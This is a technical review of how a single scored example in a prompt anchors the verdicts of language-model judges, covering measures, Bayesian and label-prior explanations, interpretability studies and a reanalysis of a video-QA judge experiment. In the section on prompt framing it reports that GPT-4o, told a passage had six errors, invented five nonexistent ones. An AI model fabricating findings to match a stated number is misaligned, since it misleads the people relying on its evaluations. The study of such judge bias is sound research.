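# How a Single In-Context Example Anchors the Judgments of Language Models

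## What anchoring by an example means and how it is measured

Many organisations use large language models to grade work. Suppose a physics teacher asks a model to mark a student's answer out of 10 and includes one example in the prompt, another student's answer with a mark of 9. Over many runs, the marks average 7.1. The teacher then replaces only the example, using one with a mark of 3, and the average falls to 6.5. If the pass mark were 7, the average mark for the same answer in this hypothetical case would be a pass with the first example and a fail with the second.

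Researchers call it anchoring when a verdict, number or case earlier in the prompt changes a model's verdict on a piece of work, even though it carries no information about that work's quality. Grading prompts often include worked examples because they can show the model what standard to apply. Any study of anchoring therefore has to separate this intended effect from the unwanted one, which looks much like it.

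### The parts of a judge prompt

A language model that scores, accepts or rejects, or ranks work on the basis of a prompt goes by the name of a judge, and the work that awaits its verdict is the judged item. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduce the arrangement to a short formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item being judged, C is the context around it, and ⊕ joins the two into one input. The model P generates the verdict E from this input, so the verdict depends on all of it. The formula does not separately handle material that serves only as illustration.

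The context usually begins with instructions that set the task, often followed by a rubric that lists the criteria and may describe what each score means. For example, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) divides a scale from 0 to 5 into six bands, from unacceptable to excellent, and sets the threshold for acceptance at 4.0. Any examples come next, followed by the item to be judged. A prompt without examples is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot.

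Verdicts take three main forms. The judge may give a score, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. It may accept or reject an item by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. It may also compare two items and name the better one, and many such comparisons yield a ranking. Gu and colleagues also list multiple-choice selection, which is rarer.

An example's contents depend on the form of the verdict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a judge that checks answers to questions about videos. Each of their examples consists of a question, the correct answer, a model's answer and a Yes or No verdict. For comparisons, *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses a template with a query, two responses and a line naming the better one. Those examples help a model write a grading program and do not go directly to a judge.

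How the judge's output is converted into a verdict also affects how anchoring shows up. In the system that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the verdict is whichever of the words "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability. A small push toward "Yes" therefore changes only the verdicts that were narrowly "No". How many cases are that close depends partly on the label prior, which is the judge's tendency to give a certain verdict regardless of the item's content.

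### What can act as an anchor

Three kinds of material in a judge prompt can anchor a verdict, and the research literature often discusses them together:

- a different item with its verdict, as in the teacher's prompt;
- a reference answer, which is a model answer to the same question, with or without a score;
- a prior score, which is an earlier score or label for the very item under judgment.

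Strictly speaking, only a different item shown with its verdict is an in-context example. The distinction matters because a judge has different reasons to consider a reference answer, a prior score and an example. The instructions normally tell the judge to compare answers with the reference, so a judge that marks correct answers down because the reference is wrong has still followed its instructions. A prior score is ordinarily evidence about the item being judged, since the previous grader presumably had grounds for it. The verdict on a different item is not evidence about the one being judged, and at most helps to show how the scale works.

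Experimenters can design studies that separate these cases. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct solution in one condition, a deliberately false solution in another, and a set of scored sample scripts in a third. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew prior scores at random, from 0 to just below the acceptance threshold, so that the scores carried no information about the answers. The judge had no way to detect this because the prompt presented each score as a genuine earlier evaluation.

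Experiments with reference answers and prior scores are thus indirect evidence on the effect of examples. They can show that extra material in a prompt changes verdicts, but not how much a scored example of a different item would change them.

### Anchoring in human judgment

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune to give their subjects a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel showed 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel showed 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people starting from the number and adjusting too little, but psychologists have since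 proposed several other explanations. The term describes only the direction of the shift, so applying it to language models does not imply that they share a mechanism with people.

Bornmann and Ganser (2025) ran an experiment that comes closer to grading. In *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, they asked scientists to rate papers they had once cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some received a random access code for the questionnaire and first had to say whether the paper's quality was above or below that number. A code 10 points higher raised the rating by about 1 point, or by about 0.7 points when the scientists knew that the code served as an anchor.

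In these experiments the judgments moved toward the anchor, which psychologists call assimilation. Judgments can also move away from an earlier case, which is called contrast. For example, a mediocre essay can look better after a poor one and worse after a brilliant one. According to *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017), early experiments on essay marking mostly found contrast, but the 2017 study found assimilation. It analysed 146,727 scores from a Chinese college entrance examination, in which a computer had randomly distributed the essays among 88 markers. An essay that followed nine high scores in a row received about 1.8 points more, on a 20-point scale, than an essay that followed none. Runs of nine are very rare. In a more ordinary comparison, an essay that followed four high scores received about 0.6 points more than an essay that followed one.

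Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when the items resemble one another, when markers feel certain, and when markers lack the motivation or energy to compare. Experiments with inexperienced raters who made few ratings typically found contrast. It is not obvious which description fits a language model with one example in its prompt, so a measure of anchoring should allow for both assimilation and contrast.

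### The pull of an example

A convenient measure is the pull of an example. It is the difference between the mean scores after a high and a low example, divided by the difference between the scores of the two examples:

pull = (mean after high example − mean after low example) / (score of high example − score of low example)

For the teacher's prompts, the pull is (7.1 − 6.5) / (9 − 3) = 0.6 / 6 = 0.1, so the judge's marks move by a tenth of a point for every point of difference between the examples' scores. A pull of 0 means that changing the example doesn't change the mean, a pull of 1 means that the marks move as far as the example's score does, and a negative pull indicates contrast.

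The measure closely resembles the anchoring index that Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), except that theirs uses medians instead of means. The wheel of fortune experiment yields (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36, and Bornmann and Ganser's access codes yield a value near 0.1. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6 and reports averages between 0.28 and 0.62 for eleven language models. Those figures come from general estimation questions, such as the number of fjords in Norway, and from prompts that first made the model compare its estimate with the anchor. A judge's prompt contains the whole item, so there is little reason to expect an anchoring effect of the same size. Huang and colleagues also take the absolute value of the ratio, which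 counts contrast as assimilation.

A single ratio can hide which example moved the marks. Suppose the teacher also runs the prompt without any example and the marks again average 6.5. The low example then has no effect, and the high example accounts for the entire difference. Researchers can detect this by computing a separate index for each anchor, as *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* does for human respondents. The index is the shift away from the unanchored value divided by the distance from that value to the anchor. Here it is 0.6 / 2.5, or 0.24, for the high example and 0 for the low one. A study without a zero-shot baseline cannot show whether the effect is one-sided.

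An example answer marked 9 is normally better than one marked 3, so the teacher's two prompts differ in their text as well as in the score, and the pull reflects both. To isolate the effect of the score, an experimenter has to keep the example's text fixed and change only its score.

For yes-or-no verdicts, which have no numerical distance to divide by, the natural counterpart is the difference in acceptance rate (the share of items that receive a positive verdict). In one-shot prompts, Ahmad and colleagues found an acceptance rate about 5 points higher after a Yes example than after a No example on one set of questions, and about 7 points higher on another. They used only two examples of each kind and also gave the same examples to the model that wrote the answers, so the difference may not come from the judge alone.

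*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calculates the fraction of all movement in a judge's verdicts that is toward the label in the prompt. This captures the direction of the movement well, but not its size. If only two verdicts change and both move toward the label, the fraction is the same as if two hundred had.

### When a shift is an improvement

People add examples to judge prompts to change the verdicts. For instance, if a zero-shot judge gives a 5 where human graders give a 7, and an example with a human mark brings the judge to 6.8, the 1.8-point shift is an improvement. This intended effect, calibration by example, brings the judge's scale or threshold into line with the one people use. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that even prior scores can aid calibration among human raters whose individual ratings are noisy.

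We cannot tell calibration from bias by the pull alone, and how to interpret it depends on how the experimenter made the examples. Suppose both of the teacher's examples carry the marks that competent human graders gave them. The marks then come from the same scale, and a judge that had learned this scale would give the student's answer the same mark after either example. In that case, the gap of 0.6 must be at least partly error, since at most one of the two averages can equal the human mark.

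If the experimenter instead labels the same example answer 9 in one prompt and 3 in the other, the prompts imply different standards, one lenient and one severe. A judge that marks more generously after the 9 has arguably learned from its example as intended, and the fault lies with the example. This experiment is good evidence of how strongly a verdict in the prompt steers the judge, but weaker evidence that the judge would go wrong with a correctly labeled example.

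### Agreement with human graders

Researchers test whether an example has improved a judge by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. They measure absolute accuracy, which is how close the judge's scores are to human scores, and rank-order agreement, which is how closely the judge's ranking of the items by quality matches the human ranking.

The usual measure of absolute accuracy is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. For rank order, it is Spearman's correlation, which compares the items' positions in the two rankings and runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. If there are no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items.

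Yeadon and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two properties with five essays to which human markers give 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A judge that returns these marks in reverse order gives the best essay the lowest mark, yet its marks have the same distribution as the human ones, with the same mean and spread. The rank differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 40, so the rank correlation is 1 − 240/120 = −1. The table compares this judge with two others.

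| Judge's marks for the five essays | Mean | Mean absolute error | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 (reversed) | 16 | 4.8 | −1 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 (no distinctions) | 16 | 2.4 | undefined |
| 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 (five marks too harsh) | 11 | 5.0 | 1 |

The judge that makes no distinctions has the lowest mean absolute error of the three, and the harsh judge has the highest. But only the harsh judge can tell a good essay from a bad one, and adding five marks to each of its scores would make them perfect. In the same way, an anchoring example that draws all marks toward a typical human mark will reduce the mean absolute error even if the judge has become no better at recognising quality.

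For accept-or-reject verdicts, the simplest measure is the percentage of items on which judge and human agree, but two graders who mostly say yes will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says yes. Chance-level agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The two human annotators in Ahmad and colleagues' study agreed on 85% of the answers in one set, a kappa of 0.69. For numerical marks, a weighted version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

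Acceptance rates can mislead in the same way as a matching distribution of marks. With one of Ahmad and colleagues' few-shot prompts, the judge accepted 58.0% of 200 answers, and the human consensus accepted 56.5%. The judge wrongly accepted 33 answers and wrongly rejected 30, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the total. It was still wrong on 63 of the 200 answers, and its kappa was only about 0.36.

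## Why one example can shift a verdict: theory and evidence from inside models

Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. For instance, when GPT-3 received the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", it gave the highest probability to "Polish" without being told to name nationalities. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it learns from the examples lasts only while they stay in the prompt.

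A judge can learn several things from a single graded answer. The layout shows where the verdict goes and what form it takes. A mark of 9 shows that the scale is numeric and reaches at least 9. The answer and its mark together also give a little information about the standard, by showing what kind of work one grader gave a 9. But a single example is a very poor guide to how common each verdict is, because it can display only one. A model that has learned to continue patterns may still treat a lone 9 as a sign that high marks are common.

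### Early experiments on example labels

Most early research on in-context learning used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Each example's answer is its label, which corresponds to a judge's verdict. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 on such tasks and found that the models favoured certain labels regardless of the text being classified. They favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt (majority-label bias) or near its end (recency bias), and words that were common in their training text (common-token bias).

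When a prompt contains only one example, that example's label is both the most common and the most recent, and models can favor a label for either reason. On a task with 14 topics, adding one example to the prompt lowered mean accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model often repeating the label of its only example. They also found that the most recent label could outweigh the most common one. After three positive reviews followed by one negative one, the smallest GPT-3 model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although only half of them were.

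The models also repeated example answers in tasks without a fixed set of labels. When they completed factual statements after four examples, 50.2% of their answers repeated one of the four example answers, but repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time.

A year later, another experiment seemed to show that it hardly matters whether the labels are correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and models with up to 175 billion parameters, this lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes caused larger drops. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly, and using example texts from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded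 that the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

The two results are compatible. Min and colleagues drew their random labels evenly from the possible ones, so a set of 16 was usually too balanced to cause much majority-label bias. They also measured performance, not how often the model gave each answer. A single example can't be balanced, so the study gives no reason to think that a judge would ignore a wrong mark on the only example in its prompt. Even with many examples, one of the models, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

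These were mostly models without the instruction training that today's judges receive. More recently, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested single examples with four open models on natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one text follows from another. The example's label still mattered, but its effect depended on the model. Both Llama models and Gemma 2 performed best on all three datasets with an example labelled "entailment", while Mistral performed best on all three with an example that had a different label.

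Later papers extended the list of biases. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a bias that depends on the length of the label, and cited research in which models learned to associate labels with the length of the input instead of its meaning. According to *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025), the prior probability of each label varies with the examples in the prompt, so a single estimate of these priors for the model would miss part of the bias.

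### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A shift after one example is not necessarily a malfunction. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats the examples as evidence about a hidden concept that all of them share. In the opening example, the concept would be something like a biography that gives a name and then a nationality. The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable each one is in light of the prompt:

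p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Xie and colleagues did not study grading, but their idea applies to it if the hidden concept is the marker's standard. Suppose the teacher from the previous section labels the same example answer 9 in one prompt and 3 in another. The judge initially assigns equal probability to a lenient standard, by which the student's answer deserves 7.3, and a severe one, by which it deserves 6.3. A lenient marker is four times as likely as a severe one to give the example answer a 9, and a quarter as likely to give it a 3.

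After the 9, the probability of the lenient standard rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected mark is 0.8 × 7.3 + 0.2 × 6.3 = 7.1. After the 3, it falls to 0.2, and the expected mark is 6.5. These are the same averages as in the teacher's original prompts, and the judge reaches them without any error of reasoning, by treating each mark as honest evidence about the standard.

The mathematical results are weaker for one example than for many. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others. In the proof, the weight of each wrong concept is multiplied by a factor of the form exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r tends to a negative number. This factor approaches zero with many examples, but a single example may rule out very little, so the model's initial assumptions still have a large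 influence.

Xie and colleagues also showed that longer examples can reduce the error, so both the text and the label of an example carry information. They tested the theory on small models trained on artificial data. Those models, too, were sensitive to the order of the examples, and in some settings they did better with no examples than with a few.

Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later analysis in which the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the length of the prompt, so it too is loosest for short prompts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal state.

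### The label-prior account

A simpler explanation is that the example makes its own verdict more likely on every item, whatever the item contains. For a judge that answers Yes or No, we can state this in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them to probabilities. Let m be the logit for Yes minus the logit for No. The judge accepts an item when this margin is above zero. On the label-prior account, an example adds the same constant b to the margin of every item, so the judge now accepts when

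m + b > 0

The constant is positive for a Yes example and negative for a No example. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

acceptance rate = Φ((μ + b) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1. Without an example, the judge accepts Φ(0.2), or 58% of the items. An example that adds 1 raises this to Φ(1.2), or 88%, and an example that subtracts 1 lowers it to Φ(−0.8), or 21%.

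The constant shifts every margin equally, so the order of the items doesn't change. A judge could thus accept far too many answers and still give better answers higher margins. Zhao and colleagues found that, with one prompt, GPT-3 called too many film reviews positive but would have been 94% accurate if the threshold had been a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. Raising the threshold this way is the same as subtracting about 0.75 from every margin. They wrote that the three biases usually produce a simple shift like this, though they illustrated it with a single prompt.

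They also observed the label prior directly by giving the model an input with no content. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 rated the input "N/A" as positive with a probability of 61.8%, or a log-odds margin of about 0.48. This test is the basis of a correction method called contextual calibration.

The simple model predicts movement in both directions, but Ahmad and colleagues found that mostly-Yes examples raised a judge's acceptance rate while mostly-No examples did not lower it. They suggest that the judge already leaned toward Yes, which offset the effect of the No examples. In the model above, however, a lean toward Yes makes the effect of No examples larger. With a mean margin of 0.2, more items lie just above zero than just below it, so acceptance falls from 58% to 21% but rises only from 58% to 88%. To produce a one-sided result, the No examples would have to add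 a much smaller constant than the Yes examples, or the margins would have to be clustered just below zero. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the margins, so we cannot tell from their data which of these possibilities is correct.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

On the honest-evidence account, which follows from the Bayesian view, the shift depends on how surprising the example's mark is. A 9 is weak evidence about the marker when the answer is brilliant, but it suggests leniency when the answer is mediocre.

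Another possibility is similarity matching, in which the judge gives an item the verdict of the example it most resembles. The resemblance may be superficial, as when models associate labels with the length of the input. On this account, an example affects similar items much more than dissimilar ones, rather than shifting all verdicts equally.

The judge may also just copy the example's score. Language models often repeat words from their prompts, and a score is short and easy to repeat. For Yes-or-No verdicts, copying can look exactly like a label prior and may even cause it. The two differ when the judge gives numerical marks, because copying makes one mark more frequent, while a general shift also affects neighbouring marks.

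The table shows what each account predicts for a high example, a low example, and an irrelevant one, such as a hotel review rated 9 in a prompt for marking physics.

| Account | Example marked 9 | Example marked 3 | Hotel review rated 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label prior | Marks rise on all items | Marks fall on all items | Marks rise, perhaps by less |
| Honest evidence | Marks rise if the 9 looks generous | Marks fall if the 3 looks harsh | No change |
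| Similarity matching | Marks rise on similar answers | Marks fall on similar answers | Little change |
| Copying | More marks of exactly 9 | More marks of exactly 3 | More marks of exactly 9 |

Average marks often can't separate these accounts. Suppose the judge would give the student's answer about 6.9 without an example, but copies the example's mark in one run out of ten. Its average is then 0.9 × 6.9 + 0.1 × 9, or about 7.1, after an example marked 9, and about 6.5 after one marked 3. The Bayesian judge produced the same two averages. An experimenter would have to look at the individual marks, which would include an unusual number of 9s or 3s if the judge were copying.

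Irrelevant anchors provide a sharper test of why a judge's estimates shift. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines source selectivity as the anchoring index for an informative anchor minus the index for an irrelevant one. Selectivity should be clearly positive if the judge treats anchors as evidence and near zero if it copies any number it sees.

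Huang and colleagues used relevant numbers in the higher-or-lower comparisons mentioned earlier. In a separate test, the prompt mentioned an unrelated number, such as a slot machine result, before asking for the weight of a pelican. The relevant numbers had a marked effect on 47.7% of the questions for a Llama model with one billion parameters, and on 33.3% for Qwen3, a much larger reasoning model. For the irrelevant numbers, the figures were 67.5% and 5.0%. The stronger model was much better at ignoring irrelevant numbers, but only somewhat better at resisting relevant ones. This fits the honest-evidence account better than indiscriminate copying, at least for strong models. However, the two tests used different criteria for an effect, and the one for irrelevant numbers counted shifts in either direction.

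Other results show that strong models do sometimes reproduce a number from the prompt. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in short passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. For four GPT and Claude models, the reported count moved by 82–94% of the difference between the two stated counts. For two Gemini models, it moved by about 5% or less. In one case, GPT-4o found a single genuine error when given no count. When told there were six, it listed the same error and invented five more.

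This task is similar to judging, but the stated count was a claim about the passage itself, not a score on a different item. The prompt also stated that the text had exactly that many errors and instructed the model to find them, so the models may have been following instructions, as Yang points out. The experiment therefore can't isolate copying, but it does show that a judge may produce reasons to support a number it was given.

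A grading experiment without any examples suggests that score numbers affect judges' verdicts independently of their stated meaning. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers in scoring rubrics, so that 1 instead of 5 meant "excellent", and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would have given the same verdicts. They also ran the original rubric twice to measure random variation. When GPT-4o mini graded summaries, its scores matched in 90% of cases between the two original runs, but in only 65% between the original and reversed rubrics. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations.

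The honest-evidence account does not easily explain this result, because the rubric clearly stated what each number meant. But the judges may have been used to scales on which higher is better. Kim and colleagues put no scored example in the prompt, so their experiment shows that a judge can be sensitive to the numbers themselves but does not test whether it copies them from examples.

### Evidence from output probabilities and internal pathways

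Several researchers have looked for anchoring in a model's probabilities and internal computations. Their experiments used general estimation questions rather than grading tasks, with bare numbers rather than worked examples as anchors. These experiments can therefore show how a number in a prompt affects the output, but we can only infer whether the mark on an example affects a model's grading through the same mechanism.

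In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) studied six small open models, the largest with seven billion parameters. Each prompt presented a low or a high number, then asked what percentage of countries in the United Nations belonged to a certain group. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the average answer from the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than by sampling answers. With anchors of 10 and 65, the averages typically differed by 7.17 percentage points, a pull of 0.13. Most shifts were toward the anchor, though some questions produced shifts in the opposite direction.

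Valencia-Clavijo then estimated how much the anchor contributed to these probabilities, using the Banzhaf value, a method from voting theory. The method divides the prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. For each candidate answer, it measures how much adding the anchor changes the answer's log-probability, averaged over all eight combinations of the other three parts.

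The contributions did not always match the behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the estimates, but its average contribution was smaller than the low anchor's. One likely reason is that Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 candidate answers. If an anchor makes high answers more probable and low answers less probable, it can shift the estimate a lot while these changes cancel out in the average. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against any of the accounts above.

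Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in a model the anchor has its effect. This method copies some internal activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones restore the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they did not clearly outweigh the words that named the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens early, while the model is still combining words into larger units of meaning. However, they examined only ten questions, all selected because the model showed anchoring on them.

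A larger study found that the location depends on the model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and a control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs. They measured the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the anchor, a margin much like the one in the label-prior account. The anchor lowered this margin in all four models tested, and the average estimate fell after low anchors and rose after high ones.

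Owusu and colleagues then treated each model as a network of components and estimated how much each component and connection contributed to the change in the margin. To check the estimates, they kept the values of the highest-ranked parts from the control prompt and gave all other parts their values from the anchored prompt. On a scale where 1 is the best possible recovery of the original margin, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the comparable method for ranking components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend more on how information flows between components than on a few biased components. In the Llama models, the important connections were mostly in the earlier layers, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in the Qwen models they were mostly in the middle and later layers.

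Low and high anchors largely acted through the same pathways. About two-thirds of the top-ranked connections were the same for both, and connections ranked using low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. We would expect this overlap if a single process moves the answer up or down depending on the number. It fits both the label-prior and the copying accounts, and does not support the idea that low anchors work through a separate, weaker mechanism.

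The further training that turns a base model into an assistant changed which connections mattered most. It also made the margins fall further, but the answers did not always shift more. In Llama, the drop in the margin after a high anchor grew from 0.31 to 1.41, while the upward shift in the average estimate shrank from 4.2% to 2.3% of the range of options. One possible reason, based on the formula for the acceptance rate, is that further training widens the spread of the margins. The effect of a constant depends on its size relative to that spread, so a larger constant may change fewer answers if the spread also grows.

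The same reasoning would explain an earlier experimental finding about confidence. According to Owusu and colleagues, *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence are susceptible even when accurate. A confident answer has a large margin, so a modest push doesn't overturn it, whether or not it is right.

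It is unclear whether these results extend to judges that answer only Yes or No. When Owusu and colleagues reduced the number of options from nine to two, the usual pattern became unstable. Estimates from the assistant version of Qwen moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of the questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, the high anchor lowered the estimate on average.

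## Experiments that change the verdict or score on the example

An experimenter can measure how strongly an example's verdict steers a judge by keeping the judged items fixed and changing only that verdict. The main experiments on judges come close to this but replace the whole example, so their results reflect both its verdict and its text.

### Four examples with mostly Yes or mostly No verdicts

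The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from Ahmad and colleagues. A video model answered questions about short clips, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The questions came from NExT-QA, where the correct answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. The judge's prompt contained four examples, and the experiment used four such sets. The share of Yes verdicts was 25% in one set, 50% in two and 75% in one. All the examples came from NExT-QA, even when the judge was scoring MSVD-QA answers.

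For each dataset, two people labelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They disagreed on 30 answers in one dataset and 28 in the other, and a separate language model broke the ties. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the video model's answers to these questions were identical whichever examples the prompt contained, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge.

| Yes verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA: acceptance rate | Wrongly accepted (of 87) | Wrongly rejected (of 113) | MSVD-QA: acceptance rate | Wrongly accepted (of 73) | Wrongly rejected (of 127) |
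|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 |
| 50%, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 |
| 50%, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 |
| 75% | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | | | 63.5% | | |

With the 75% set, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. On NExT-QA it accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected (76%), compared with 33 (38%) with the 25% set. On MSVD-QA it accepted 71% of the answers people had rejected with the 75% set and 42% with the 25% set. The judge's acceptance rates with the 25% set stayed within 1.5 points of the human ones, so that set did not have the opposite effect.

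The close match with the human rate is less impressive because the tiebreaking model agreed with the more lenient annotator. A stricter tiebreaker would have lowered the human rate and made the judge look too lenient with every example set. The comparison between example sets doesn't depend on the tiebreaker.

The judge made fewer errors with the 75% set than with the first balanced set, 73 versus 82 on NExT-QA and 65 versus 74 on MSVD-QA. But errors with the 75% set were mostly in one direction, while errors with the balanced set nearly cancelled out in the acceptance rate. This matters if the acceptance rate is the reported result. On the full NExT-QA test set, the video model would have scored 82.2% with the 75% set and an average of 55.4% with the other three. On MSVD-QA, it would have scored 82.7% and 67.1%.

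The error counts also allow a check of the label-prior account from the previous section, in which an example adds the same constant to every margin. If that is right, the judge should become more generous to good and bad answers alike, without getting worse at telling them apart. Signal detection theory has a measure for this, d′, which is the distance between the average margins of good and bad answers in standard deviations:

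d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of good answers accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of bad answers accepted)

Here a good answer is one that people accepted, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On NExT-QA, d′ is 0.84 for the 75% set and between 0.43 and 0.93 for the other sets. On MSVD-QA, it is 0.71 for the 75% set and between 0.56 and 0.95 for the others. With all four sets, the judge was poor at recognising good answers, and the 75% set mainly changed its tendency to output Yes.

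### Why mostly No examples did not lower acceptance

The lack of an effect in the other direction is harder to explain with the label-prior account. With the balanced sets, the judge accepted an average of 55.25% of the NExT-QA answers, which implies a mean margin 0.13 standard deviations above zero. The 75% set raised acceptance to 86.0%, which requires increasing that margin by about 0.95 standard deviations. If the 25% set reduced it by the same amount, acceptance would fall to Φ(−0.82), or 21%, but it was 58.0%. The same calculation for MSVD-QA predicts 40%, but the actual rate was 64.0%.

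The bias toward Yes that Ahmad and colleagues propose is too small to explain this, since 0.13 standard deviations can cancel only a small part of a shift of 0.95. There is also little sign of such a bias on NExT-QA, where the judge with balanced examples accepted slightly fewer answers than people did.

Clustered margins could also produce the pattern, but only if about 30% of the NExT-QA answers had margins just below zero and hardly any had margins just above it, which would be a strange coincidence. The remaining possibility is that the 25% set added almost nothing to the margins, though we can't confirm this without a record of them.

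Other judges respond more strongly to No than to Yes. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts in code review, content moderation and nutrition. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after earlier turns in which the answers were mostly yes or mostly no. The mostly-no conversations shifted the verdicts about 1.5 times as much as the mostly-yes ones. Earlier turns in a conversation differ from worked examples, but the result makes it unlikely that language models in general respond only to Yes verdicts.

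Temkit's results support one part of the margin model and count against another. Items on which the model was uncertain shifted by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for items on which it always gave the same answer. We would expect this if a constant push mostly overturns close decisions. But 5 earlier turns had the same effect as 50, so the pushes from separate verdicts can't simply add up. Temkit did not establish at what point below 5 turns the effect levels off, so we don't know how much of the effect a single verdict would produce.

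The baseline also affects whether the effect in Ahmad and colleagues' study is one-sided. They compared the judge with people, but it can also be compared with the same judge when its prompt has no examples. On the MSVD-QA test set, the zero-shot judge accepted 77.7% of the answers. The 75% set raised this to 82.7%, while the other three sets lowered it by about 10 points, to between 66% and 68%. These drops contrast with Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of verdicts can raise a reported accuracy but not lower it. Part of the drop may come from the video model, which received the same examples as the judge.

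### What else differed in the 75% set

All the evidence for a large effect of Yes verdicts comes from a single set of four examples, which also had a different mix of questions from the other sets. It contained one question about causes, two about the order of events and one that asked for a description, while the other sets contained two questions about causes and one of each other type. The example texts differed too, since no example appeared in more than one set.

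Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix of questions can't explain the jump because the judge's acceptance rate varied by only about 9 points between question types. But that figure measures how acceptance varied with the type of item being judged, not with the type of example.

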